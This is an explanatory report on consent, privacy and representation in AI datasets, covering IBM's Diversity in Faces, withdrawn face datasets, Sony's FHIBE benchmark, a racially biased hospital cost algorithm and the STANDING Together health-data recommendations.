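In March 2019 Olivia Solon of NBC News reported that the faces had come from Flickr. Many photographers had never imagined their pictures being used this way, and the people shown in them had not consented, according to Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019). A Creative Commons licence covers the photographer's copyright but does not give consent on behalf of the people in the picture. Harvey (2021), in *IBM Diversity in Faces*, analysed a sample of the dataset and found "party", "family", "wedding" and "friends" among its ten most common tags. IBM also did not credit the photographers, although many of their licences required it.

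IBM replied that it had followed privacy principles and gave access only to verified researchers. It also offered to remove people who objected. *Diverse Faces, Diverse Lenses*, Raicu's case study from an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, explains why this offer did little to help. Photographers had to email links to the pictures they wanted removed, but they had no easy way to find out which of their pictures IBM had used. IBM would not remove pictures from copies of the dataset it had already shared, and about 250 organisations had asked for access by then.

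Better balance would have made the privacy problem worse for minorities. Suppose a group makes up 5% of a photo collection, and a balanced dataset takes half of its faces from that group. Each member of the group is then 19 times as likely to be included as someone outside it. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing face recognition, describes this as a tension between privacy and representation, and uses IBM's dataset as an example. Asking people for consent first avoids the problem, but collecting a million faces that way is very expensive.

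The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to get written consent before it collects measurements of a person's face. Harvey gives the damages as $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional one. In 2020, Illinois residents whose photographs were in the dataset sued IBM and four companies they accused of using it: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and FaceFirst.

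None of the five cases ended in a final ruling that IBM or the others had broken the law:

| Company | How the case ended |
|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon | The companies won without a trial |
| IBM | The plaintiffs agreed to drop their claims in May 2023 |
| FaceFirst | Both sides agreed to end the case |
| Google | Settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms |

In *Vance et al v. Microsoft Corporation* (2022), the US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled for Microsoft in October. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that the Microsoft and Amazon rulings were based mainly on where the conduct took place. The Illinois law does not apply to conduct outside the state, and too little of it had happened in Illinois. MLex's *Plaintiffs in US IBM facial-recognition privacy case agree to drop claims* (2023) reports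 the end of the IBM case. Google also won a dismissal at first, in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended their complaint, and Google got only part of the amended complaint dismissed before it settled, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*.

Early rulings let the lawsuits go ahead, but the cases ended without settling whether companies need written consent even for public photographs. *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies* (2022) was therefore premature in treating that requirement as established. Still, five years of litigation is a strong reason for a company to avoid publishing a dataset like this one, whatever the outcome.

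The lawsuits also revealed that researchers working with Amazon and Microsoft had looked at the dataset and found it unsuitable, according to Perkins Coie's *Amazon and Microsoft Win Summary Judgment*. One reason was that the photographs were not demographically balanced. A further claim, that both companies had profited unfairly from the photographs, failed because they had not used the dataset to improve their products.

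By January 2020, the download link on IBM's website led to a general page about trust in AI. People who had asked for the data complained on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that IBM had ended access without explanation. IBM left the face recognition business in June 2020. There is little evidence that the dataset reduced any disparity. IBM's own gender classifier had already improved in tests in August 2018, five months before the dataset's release.

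### What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

Removing a download link does not remove the copies people already have. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied the extent of this problem in two other datasets that their creators took down in April 2019.

Microsoft had published MS-Celeb-1M in 2016, with about 10 million images of nearly 100,000 people. Its creators had collected the images from the web without asking the people in them, and many of the "celebrities" were fairly ordinary people. Its users included militaries and the Chinese companies SenseTime and Megvii, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. DukeMTMC, also from 2016, was video of people walking around Duke University's campus, and researchers used it to develop software that follows a person from one camera to the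 next. Its creators had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming outdoors and by making the footage available without protections.

Peng and colleagues looked for papers that cited either dataset, or anything derived from it, and read a fifth of them. They counted how many papers published in 2020 had used the data and noted in what form.

| Dataset | Uses in 2020 papers | Through the original | Through a derived dataset | Through a pre-trained model |
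|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M | 54 | 11 | 17 | 26 |
| DukeMTMC | 73 | 1 | 72 | 0 |

This was a one-fifth sample, so the full set of papers probably contains several hundred uses. Researchers were still using the data more than a year after the withdrawals. Some of them may have started work before the withdrawal, or already had a paper under review, so the figures don't show that hundreds of people ignored it.

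The table also shows why. People make derived datasets by cropping the original pictures, cleaning up errors or adding labels. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, was still available and accounted for 63 of the 73 uses of the Duke footage. A pre-trained model has already been trained on the data, and other people can download and adapt it without seeing the photographs. Peng and colleagues found 20 collections of code on GitHub that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The original images were also still available on sites that archive and share files.

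Some derived datasets were riskier than the originals. The researchers examined 41, including some based on Labeled Faces in the Wild, and found that 21 made a new and ethically sensitive use possible, such as recognising people in masks. Seven added labels such as race, gender or "attractiveness".

Licences did little to limit this. Microsoft had allowed MS-Celeb-1M to be used only for noncommercial research. Of 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on it, only three repeated that restriction, nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. In online discussions, programmers said that almost everyone assumes a dataset's licence doesn't apply to models trained on it. Peng and colleagues treat these discussions as anecdotes, which seems right, but the missing restrictions are documented.

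A later paper, *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023), found only four GitHub projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022. This might be a real decline, but the paper relied on Google searches for the dataset's name, which would have missed any project that used the data under one of its several other names.

The withdrawals were also badly explained. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed its dataset "because the research challenge is over", and did not mention consent. One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised in the student newspaper, but the dataset's website showed only an error message. Neither notice asked people to stop using the data. The creators of Tiny Images, a dataset with offensive labels, did better by asking researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

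Peng and colleagues argue that creators should look after a dataset for as long as people use it, which they call stewardship. A steward would keep the licence and documentation online even after withdrawing the data, state whether the licence covers trained models, and change the terms if new risks appear. For riskier data, the steward would decide on each request for access. Peng and colleagues also want conferences to check whether a paper relies on a withdrawn dataset. This is currently difficult because none of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier, and only 6 of 60 papers gave a web address for the data.

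All this takes time, and dataset creators told the researchers that their work was already undervalued. Sharing the job among creators, conferences and users reduces the burden on each, but also makes it easier for each to leave the job to somebody else. Narayanan later took the idea to a publicly funded body. Princeton CITP's *How the National AI Research Resource can steward the datasets it hosts* applies the findings to a proposed American service that would give academics data and computing power.

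### How Sony built FHIBE

Sony AI, a research division of the Japanese electronics company, created the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE, pronounced "Fee-bee") and released it in November 2025 with a paper in *Nature*. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, taken in 81 countries and regions. Developers may use it to test models but not to train them, except for tools that detect or reduce bias. Nature Asia reports that the team compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets and judged that it set a higher standard for diversity and consent.

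*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) follows the datasheet format closely and describes how Sony made the dataset. Sony first assessed ten data vendors, companies that recruit people online for small paid tasks, then gave six of them a trial and hired four. Sony gave the vendors diversity targets for the whole collection, and the vendors found the participants.

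Participants had to be adults and correctly answer two out of three multiple-choice questions in English. Residents of mainland China, countries under American sanctions, and four American states (California, Illinois, Texas and Washington) could not take part. Hutiri and Hoag don't give a reason for excluding the four states, but Illinois, where IBM's troubles began, has a law on biometric data, as do Texas and Washington.

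These rules made the project manageable, but they limit what FHIBE can test. It excludes children, people who know no English and people living in mainland China. Excluding children is easy to defend. *About Face* (2021), a survey of how researchers evaluate face recognition, found that earlier datasets of children's faces rarely had even the parents' consent. But a developer whose product children will use needs another way to test it.

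Each participant signed a consent form warning that the photographs would be public and that somebody might misuse them, for instance to make deepfakes. Participants could submit new or old photographs, as long as the camera was a model from 2011 or later. Sony required the vendors to pay at least the minimum wage in the participant's country, so pay for the same work varied widely between countries.

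Participants can withdraw consent at any time and keep their pay. Sony has 30 days to act. It removes the person's photographs, replaces them, publishes a new version and emails every registered user asking them to delete the old one. So that it can contact users, Sony requires everyone who downloads FHIBE to register with a name, an organisation and a purpose. This system is close to the stewardship that Peng and colleagues wanted, and far better than IBM's opt-out, in which people could not find out whether they were included.

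Withdrawal has limits. It doesn't affect research or software that already exists, as the consent form makes clear. Sony also can't see whether users delete their copies. As *Saving Face* points out, a benchmark becomes less consistent when people leave it. Replacing a few people out of nearly 2,000 would hardly change the overall results but could noticeably change the score for a small group.

FHIBE's participants reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry, nationality and skin tone, along with details such as hairstyle and facial marks. They could decline to give their pronouns or to disclose a disability or pregnancy. Sony publishes the most sensitive answers only as totals. Nobody can check most of the answers against a photograph, so some may be wrong. But they are a better source of demographic labels than IBM's gender model or the names and appearances that Buolamwini and Gebru relied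 on.

A further 296 annotators located up to 33 points on each body and face in the images, such as the nose and the right hip, and divided each person into 28 kinds of region, such as facial skin or the right shoe. They also reported their own demographics, so researchers can check whether the annotations vary with who made them.

The vendors employed 184 people to check the work, and Sony then hired its own specialists to inspect every batch. They removed photographs that lacked valid consent or showed logos or copyrighted material. Sony used software to replace bystanders and number plates with plausible background, a technique called inpainting, because it protects privacy better than blurring. Sony also searched the web for copies of the submitted photographs, in case participants had been paid for pictures of strangers. Hutiri and Hoag admit that such searches miss some copies, so FHIBE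 may include a few people who never consented.

Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal advice and the data platform cost about $450,000 more. The total is roughly $74 per photograph, not counting the time that 25 researchers, engineers and managers spent on the three-year project. Alice Xiang, who led the project, says in Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) that the original plan was for "just a small dataset slightly better than the ones that were available".

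### What FHIBE can show about a model

Sony's researchers have tried FHIBE on nine tasks. Some involve locating people, such as detecting a face or working out where someone's limbs are. Others include deciding whether two photographs show the same person, sharpening a blurred face, and answering questions about a picture. Sony AI also recommends FHIBE for checking large general-purpose models such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and BLIP-2, which describes images and answers questions about them.

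In the tests, some models misgendered people because of their hairstyles, some linked African ancestry with rural settings, and some produced toxic language in response to certain prompts about gender. Sony AI says developers would not have found these problems without such a benchmark. The examples come without error rates, so they show what kinds of bias FHIBE can detect but not how common or severe those biases are. CLIP and BLIP-2 date from 2021 and 2023, and newer models may behave differently.

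The hairstyle result shows the value of detailed labels. The Pilot Parliaments Benchmark could be used to show that a program made more mistakes with darker-skinned women, but its labels covered only gender and skin type, so researchers had few clues about the cause. With FHIBE, they can compare error rates for women with short hair and women with long hair. If the rate is much higher for women with short hair, the model is probably using hair length as a proxy for gender. Adding more women to its training data would then help little if most of them had long hair.

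The association between African ancestry and the countryside is a learned stereotype that a developer could not have found with cropped faces or official portraits. FHIBE shows people in ordinary surroundings and records the setting, weather and lighting. A researcher can therefore check whether a model has responded to the scene or only to the person.

### Small groups and a single owner

FHIBE is far too small to train a large model, even if the licence allowed it. At about $30 a photograph for collection alone, a dataset the size of IBM's would cost about $30 million, and one the size of MS-Celeb-1M about $300 million. Collecting at that scale might be cheaper per photograph, but finding people from rare groups would get harder. Sony presents the ban on training as a strength, because it keeps FHIBE a tool for measuring bias. That is reasonable, but it means developers who find bias with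 FHIBE need other data to fix it.

Sony's dataset is also small for testing models. Sony aimed for equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, which would have meant about 40 people in each. If a model fails on 4 people out of 40, its true failure rate for that group could plausibly be from 4% to 23%. Having several photographs of each person only partly makes up for this, because a model that fails on one photograph of someone is likely to fail on others.

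In practice the groups are not equal in size. Hutiri and Hoag report that FHIBE has too many young people and people of African and Asian ancestry, and too few older people and people with lighter skin. So the estimates for some groups of older people must be even less certain. FHIBE can reliably detect a gap as large as those in *Gender Shades*, but not a gap of two or three percentage points between two of its 50 groups.

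Sony AI paid for FHIBE, owns it, hosts it and decides what people may do with it. Its parent company sells cameras and builds AI, so it has a commercial interest in how the industry measures bias in images. Xiang is the lead research scientist for AI ethics at Sony AI and the head of AI governance for the whole Sony Group, according to AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025). This doesn't mean that the data favour Sony's products, and anyone who registers can inspect the photographs and labels. But an outsider who finds a mistake has to ask Sony to correct it. Sony's promise to handle withdrawals also lasts only as long as FHIBE is available. If Sony loses interest and closes the website, as IBM did, people will still have copies of the data, and nobody will be there to email them about withdrawals.

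Sony's defence is that nobody else had built such a dataset. In *FHIBE*, a post on Springer Nature Communities, the team argues that developers previously had to choose between using datasets with legal and privacy risks and not checking for bias at all. Xiang hopes that FHIBE will leave developers with "fewer excuses". This defence is a good answer to the complaint that Sony should not have built FHIBE, but it doesn't explain why Sony should control the dataset permanently. An independent body could take over the register of users and the handling of withdrawals if somebody paid for it.

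The ban on training is also hard to enforce. Sony keeps a list of who downloads FHIBE but has no technical monitoring of how they use it. A developer could train a model on all 10,318 photographs and then report an excellent score. Peng and colleagues' findings about MS-Celeb-1M give reason not to rely on the licence alone to prevent this.

### The surveillance objection

Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who carried out the 2019 re-test of commercial gender classifiers, is among those who see a danger in face recognition itself. This challenges the assumption made so far that people benefit when software recognises them accurately. She told Rivero that the technology has enormous potential for surveillance, and that police can easily use it "in a way that puts communities of color at risk". If she is right, a system that works badly on a group accidentally gives its members some protection, which a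 diverse dataset helps to remove. The objection has some force because companies tied to mass surveillance used the datasets MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC in their research.

Whether the objection holds depends on which errors the developer fixes. In the National Physical Laboratory's test of the British police search tool, the tool found a far smaller share of the Black men than of the Asian men at the strictest threshold. Closing that gap would let police find 16 more of every 100 Black men they searched for. Some of those men will have committed serious crimes, and their victims may well be Black too. But if police search for Black men more often than their share of offending justifies, equal accuracy means that more of those unjustified searches succeed.

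But nobody gains from the same tool's false positives (wrong matches), which were most common for Black women. Reducing them protects people, even those who would prefer the police not to have the tool at all. In practice, a better model usually reduces missed matches too, so a developer can't offer this protection without also helping the police identify more people.

The objection is weak for many of FHIBE's other tasks. Software that detects bodies helps self-driving cars spot pedestrians, who gain no privacy if a car fails to detect them.

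Sony restricts use through FHIBE's licence, which forbids anyone to use the dataset to evaluate tools for law enforcement, emotion recognition, the detection of suspicious behaviour, or sorting people into categories by their biometric data. It also bans certain high-risk uses in areas such as work, education and immigration. These limits respect what the participants agreed to, but they also prevent a police force from using FHIBE to check its software for racial bias, although a false match does more harm in policing than almost anywhere else. A repeat of *Gender Shades* would apparently break the terms as well, because a gender classifier sorts people by their faces. Yet the licence would probably not stop a company from testing a general face-matching program on FHIBE, improving it and later selling it to the police.

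Poor accuracy doesn't reliably protect people from surveillance. Police have used face recognition despite its errors, as in the arrest of Porcha Woodruff. People who want less surveillance would do better to limit what police may do with the technology, because those limits would still work after the software improved. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, moved towards such limits in June 2020, when he told US senators that the company opposed the use of any firm's face recognition for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Raji welcomed IBM's decision to leave the market and said it would make it easier for policymakers to regulate Microsoft and Amazon, which had more customers for the technology.

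## Health data: a hospital algorithm and the STANDING Together recommendations

IBM and Sony both tried to improve the mix of people in their data, but doing so would not have fixed the best-known case of racial bias in medical software. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to decide which patients should get extra care, and it was biased because it ranked them by how much their care was likely to cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

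The extra care came from programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals want to offer them to the patients who will benefit most, and assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, to predict total medical costs in the following year. It did not use race. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted their doctors to consider it if they scored above the 55th.

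### Why equal cost did not mean equal illness

Outside researchers rarely see how a commercial algorithm works. Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. They tested whether the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and white patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y:

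E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

The algorithm roughly passes when Y is the next year's cost but fails when Y is health. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost an average of $35,541 the next year and white patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, so the gap was not just due to how doctors recorded diagnoses.

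Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had fewer operations and specialist appointments, but more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover can't be the reason. Obermeyer and colleagues point to the practical effects of poverty, such as difficulty with transport or child care, and to discrimination and mistrust. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a white doctor.

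The researchers simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many Black patients the algorithm had passed over. They replaced healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure measures the gap, and a corrected algorithm would have fallen far short of it. The simulation used data on the illnesses patients turned out to have, which no algorithm has in advance. It also swapped in only Black patients, although some white patients below the cutoff must have been sicker than people above it.

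### Replacing the label

A second experiment shows more realistically what a correction could achieve. The researchers trained three new models on the same patients and the same kinds of input, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
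|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, without adding any patients to the data. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients, which matters to insurers because the programmes exist partly to save money. Choosing the label therefore also meant deciding what the programme was for. Predicting avoidable cost is a possible compromise that fits the evidence that these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

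The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. In its data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the difference to 7,758, a fall of 84%. In 2019 the new label had only been tested, and the researchers and the manufacturer were working on a version for hospitals to use.

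Doctors had done little to correct the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked people at random from those with the same scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have raised it to 26.9%. This is relevant to the Home Office's defence of its police search tool, that people make the final decision, because people who start from a biased score may pass the bias on.

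More Black patients in the training data would not have helped. The algorithm already predicted their costs about right, and more examples would only have helped it predict more precisely how little the health system spends on them. This is an unusually pure case of the label bias described earlier.

Standardisation may even have contributed to the fault. Cost is an attractive label because insurers record it carefully for everyone, whereas health has no single agreed measure. The Society of Actuaries, an American professional body, had compared ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. Of the three models in the table, the one that predicted illness would presumably have come last by that standard.

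### How STANDING Together wrote its recommendations

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) uses the hospital algorithm as its leading example. The paper sets out the recommendations of the STANDING Together project (Standards for Data Diversity, Inclusivity and Generalisability). Researchers in Birmingham, England, led the project from December 2021, with funding from the NHS AI Lab and the Health Foundation, a charity. They released a first version in 2023 and published the recommendations in *The Lancet Digital Health* and *NEJM AI* in December 2024.

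More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the STANDING Together recommendations. The project used a Delphi process, in which participants vote on draft items over several rounds and see revised versions in between. The first online round had 194 voters and the second had 106. A third round, on a single late item, had 71. In June 2023, 26 people settled the final list of 29 items at a two-day meeting.

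The figure of 58 countries includes people who only read a draft on the project's website; the voters came from 25 countries. The online rounds removed no items, because an item dropped out only if three-quarters of voters opposed it. The meeting removed three, so the 26 people there made most of the difficult decisions. Alderman and colleagues acknowledge that people who answer long surveys may accept most items without much thought, and that working mainly in English and online excluded some people.

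### Items for people who document data and for people who use it

Eighteen of the items are for dataset curators, the people who create a dataset and make it available. Curators should explain in plain language where the data came from, why they collected it, who funded the work, and what the patients were told. They should list the groups in the dataset, including any that are missing, and describe how medical practice or equipment changed during collection. They should also report likely sources of bias. For example, pulse oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin, and a curator is more likely than a developer to know which readings came from one.

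The other 11 items are for data users, who build or test a medical AI system. Before they start, users should identify the groups the system might serve badly. They should then report its performance for each group, with the statistical uncertainty, and look for problems in groups they hadn't identified. Where they find a risk, they should plan how to monitor and reduce it. If they adjust the system to even out results between groups, for instance by using different thresholds, they should explain how and why. Alderman and colleagues do not endorse such adjustments, because researchers still disagree about whether they are valid.

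The division makes sense because, as the European Parliament's study noted, bias depends on what a dataset is used for. Insurance claims are a good record of what insurers paid, and became a biased measure of need only when a developer used them to measure it.

The next table applies the most relevant items to the hospital algorithm.

| Item | What curators or users should do | What it would have revealed |
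|---|---|---|
| 1.3f | Curators flag labels with a high risk of bias, including proxies | That cost is a poor measure of need, if the curator foresaw this use |
| 2.2a | Users identify groups at risk in advance | That Black patients might lose out, since researchers had known about the spending gap for two decades |
| 2.2b | Users check that the data represent the intended patients | Probably nothing |
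| 2.2c | Users report any patient characteristics they rely on, including proxies | That the algorithm treated cost as need |
| 2.2d | Users report performance for each group at risk | Nothing if they measured it on cost, but the whole gap if they measured it on illness |
| 2.3b | Users report differences between the purpose of the data and that of the system | That claims data exist to record payments, while the programme was looking for sick people |

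Items 2.2c and 2.3b would have prompted the right question, but the developer could have found the answer only by following 2.2d. Even then, the developer would have had to choose the right outcome, because the item does not specify one. Since the algorithm predicted cost almost equally well for Black and white patients, a manufacturer could have reported in good faith that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups.

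The hospital algorithm is also an easy test for these recommendations, because they came out after its bias was already well known. The explanations for items 1.3f and 2.2c both give the use of cost as a proxy for need as an example. The next harmful label may be one that nobody has thought to mention, which would be a harder test.

### Why the recommendations do not set a required mix of patients

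In 2021 the American, British and Canadian medical device regulators jointly published a principle that datasets should represent the intended patients, but it lacked detail. During the STANDING Together project, regulators and others said they found it hard to know how high to set the standard, and the recommendations do not set it for them.

One set of quotas probably wouldn't work for every dataset. A dataset for sickle cell disease should contain many people with ancestry in sub-Saharan Africa, because the gene is more common among them, but a dataset that matched the British population would have very few. The relevant groups also vary by country, and caste, for example, affects health in only some countries. The project's original funding was for work on bias related to race and ethnicity, but its members decided not to prescribe a list of characteristics and left people to choose those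 relevant to their own setting.

The recommendations were also a compromise between dataset curators, who wanted flexibility and little extra work, and other participants, who wanted specific targets. Under the final text, a team that can't meet an item should explain why and report the gap as a source of uncertainty. Alderman and colleagues argue that an honest account of a dataset's limits should count in its favour.

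This makes sense for curators, who often inherit data from ordinary medical care and can't add the patients who never came in. It also means that a developer can follow the recommendations and still sell a system that works badly for some people, as long as the documentation discloses this. Someone else, such as a regulator or a hospital, has to decide whether a disclosed weakness is acceptable. University of Birmingham's *New standards released to ensure medical AI is safe and effective* therefore overstates the recommendations' effect by saying that they "ensure" that health datasets represent the full diversity of patients.

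A later announcement, University of Birmingham's *New Recommendations to Increase Transparency and Tackle Potential Bias in Medical AI*, is more modest. In it Xiaoxuan Liu, who led the project, compares data to a mirror that reflects society, and says that trying to solve the problem by fixing the data is "like wiping the mirror to remove a stain on your shirt". Better data would not give Black patients the care they had missed before the algorithm scored them, but changing the data can do more than this comparison suggests. The new label removed most of the measured bias in who qualified for help, which was itself medical care.

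### Missing records, small groups and categories that do not match

Many health records don't include the patient's ethnicity, and the gaps are more common for people the health system already serves badly. Under the recommendations, curators should report what proportion of patients are listed as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", and explain why if they can. Data users should check whether the data are worse for these patients.

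A hypothetical example shows why missing ethnicity data matters. Suppose an algorithm misses 10% of sick white patients and 10% of sick Black patients whose ethnicity is recorded. It misses 30% of sick Black patients whose ethnicity is not recorded, because they see doctors less often and their records contain less information. If half of sick Black patients have no recorded ethnicity, the algorithm misses 20% of sick Black patients overall. But a comparison limited to patients with recorded ethnicity would show the same 10% miss rate for both groups.

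Filling in missing data can introduce errors, so curators who use software to guess a missing ethnicity should explain the method and also provide the original records. The hospital study had to sort people into racial groups too. Obermeyer and colleagues counted anyone who identified as Black as Black, including people who also gave another race. They then excluded those who identified with other groups and treated everyone left as white. They note that this prevented them from studying people with mixed identities.

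Recording more about patients can also put them at risk. If a dataset contains only 12 people from some ethnic group, their ages and diagnoses may be enough for a neighbour to recognise them. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. The recommendations advise curators to publish only totals for such details. But a developer who knows only that there were 12 such patients can't test how well a system works for them. The data holder could run the test itself and release the results, as NIST does for face recognition, but with 12 people the test would detect only a very large problem.

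Ethnic categories differ between countries, which causes problems when curators combine data. Most people recorded as Asian in Britain have South Asian ancestry, while the American category also includes many people of Chinese, Filipino or Vietnamese descent. A combined dataset could contain plenty of Asian patients but almost nobody from some of these groups. Curators who merge categories should explain how they did it and, where possible, supply the original categories. This is a weaker form of standardisation than using a common set of categories, but it lets later users undo the merger.

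### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

The recommendations are voluntary, although funders and regulators may choose to make them compulsory. *Data Fit for Health Equity* (Laws and Cockburn, 2025) reports that the British and Australian medical device regulators and Britain's Medical Research Council have acknowledged them. Laws was a lead author on the recommendations, so she had good reason to mention any further steps by regulators. The paper concludes that adoption needs more work, and that people still lack the tools and guidance to put the recommendations into practice.

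The British regulator, the MHRA, lists STANDING Together in its plan for regulating medical software, as a tool for identifying bias, but this does not make the recommendations mandatory. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) requires makers of AI medical devices to hold evidence clear enough for others to evaluate the device's safety and performance. A company could use the recommendations to help prepare that evidence.

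Journals and data holders were involved from the start. Editors from *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Nature Medicine* and *NEJM AI* co-wrote the recommendations, as did the director of the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, which supplies British patient records to researchers. Yet *Dataset documentation for responsible AI* (Heinke, Huang and colleagues, May 2026) still called on journals, funders and data repositories to issue clear guidelines.

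Heinke and colleagues also checked whether existing documentation formats would capture the information that STANDING Together recommends. They split the 18 items for curators into 51 pieces of information and looked for each in five formats, including the datasheet and the Dataset Nutrition Label. The Healthsheet, a version of the datasheet that Google researchers adapted for medicine in 2022, covered the most, with 29 of the 51. Google's Data Card covered the fewest, with 16.

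Thirteen were missing from all five formats, including a description of any bias that labelling might have introduced. A curator could therefore complete all five without having to consider the kind of fault that affected the hospital algorithm.

Few people complete these documentation forms. The researchers searched papers, websites and GitHub and found about 260 completed forms. Only 18 described health datasets, and two of those were Healthsheets. Of 1,332 works that cited the datasheet proposal, only 64 contained or mentioned a completed datasheet. The search would have missed forms that companies keep private, but those are of little use to outside developers.

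The main obstacle is probably the amount of work. Heinke and colleagues wrote a Healthsheet for their own diabetes dataset, AI-READI, and the task took more than 15 people over two months. They know of no career or funding rewards for doing this. In their survey of 29 people who create or use health data, users rated the forms useful or very useful in 37 of 45 evaluations. The sample was small and probably drew people who already cared about the subject, but the result fits the general problem that curators do the work while others benefit. Alderman and colleagues want funders to cover the cost.

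Nobody appears to have counted how many health datasets meet the final recommendations, but the STANDING Together team tested its draft on published datasets for COVID-19, breast screening and heart failure. Reviews of datasets in several areas of medicine, some by members of the team, had found poor diversity and generally little information about who was included. In many cases an outsider could not have told whether a group was underrepresented.

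### A planned standard for hospitals

STANDING Together is aimed mainly at people who supply data or build AI systems. A planned international specification, ISO/IEC TS 26312, is for the hospitals and other health organisations that buy them. According to ISO's *Identification and treatment of unwanted bias in AI by healthcare*, the specification will cover how these organisations should identify and address bias when they buy, introduce and monitor AI. It will apply to organisations of any size, from hospitals to pharmacies, and cover bias from labels as well as from unrepresentative data.

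The project is at an early stage. In February 2026, national standards bodies were still voting on whether to start it, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Work began on 19 March, according to a page of the same title from DIN, the German standards body. A joint group from the international committees on AI and on health informatics is responsible for the project.

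Hospitals are a sensible place to look for this kind of bias because they hold diagnoses, test results and often patients' ethnicity. They can compare a system's scores with how ill people really are, which is how researchers found the cost algorithm's fault. A small clinic would struggle to do this because it has far fewer patients than the almost 50,000 whose records Obermeyer and colleagues used. The specification also excludes the development of AI systems, which ISO expects other standards to cover. A hospital that discovered a bad label could refuse to buy the product or press the manufacturer to change it, as the researchers did in 2019, but it usually could not replace the label itself.

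## Experiments with balanced training data

The 2019 re-test of commercial face classifiers could not show whether a better mix of training photographs had produced the improvements, because the companies may have changed other things too. To isolate the effect of the mix, researchers train the same model several times, changing only how many people from each group are in the training data, and test every version on the same people.

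### Where balance helped

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, tested how gender balance in training data affects models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. They built equal-sized training sets from a public collection of 112,120 images labelled for 14 diseases, with women supplying 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the images in each set. Men and women had the same number of cases of each disease. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

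Models trained only on X-rays of men did worse on women, and models trained only on women did worse on men. Even when one sex made up a quarter of the training images, models did significantly worse on that sex, on average, than models trained on a balanced set. Models trained on the balanced set did about as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. The drop for the sex missing from training also appeared with two other neural network designs and in a second X-ray collection.

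*FairTalking-Bench* (2026) also found that balanced training data improved deepfake detectors, which judge whether a video of someone talking is real. It compared two training sets, each with 1,104 real and 1,104 fake videos, matched for the number of people and the software used to make the fakes. One set was demographically balanced. The other was 65.3% male, 39.7% white and 11.4% Black. Detectors trained on the balanced set were consistently more accurate and had smaller disparities between demographic groups.

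Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, found a more lopsided pattern. They trained models to tell malignant from benign skin lesions on seven sets of images, ranging from all men to all women, with ages and the share of cancers held constant. The ordinary model did better on men when men supplied three-quarters or more of the images, but equally well on both sexes when the numbers were equal and when women supplied 95%. Women therefore needed a larger share of the images than men did for the model to perform equally well on both. The researchers ran no significance tests, so the exact shape of this pattern is uncertain.

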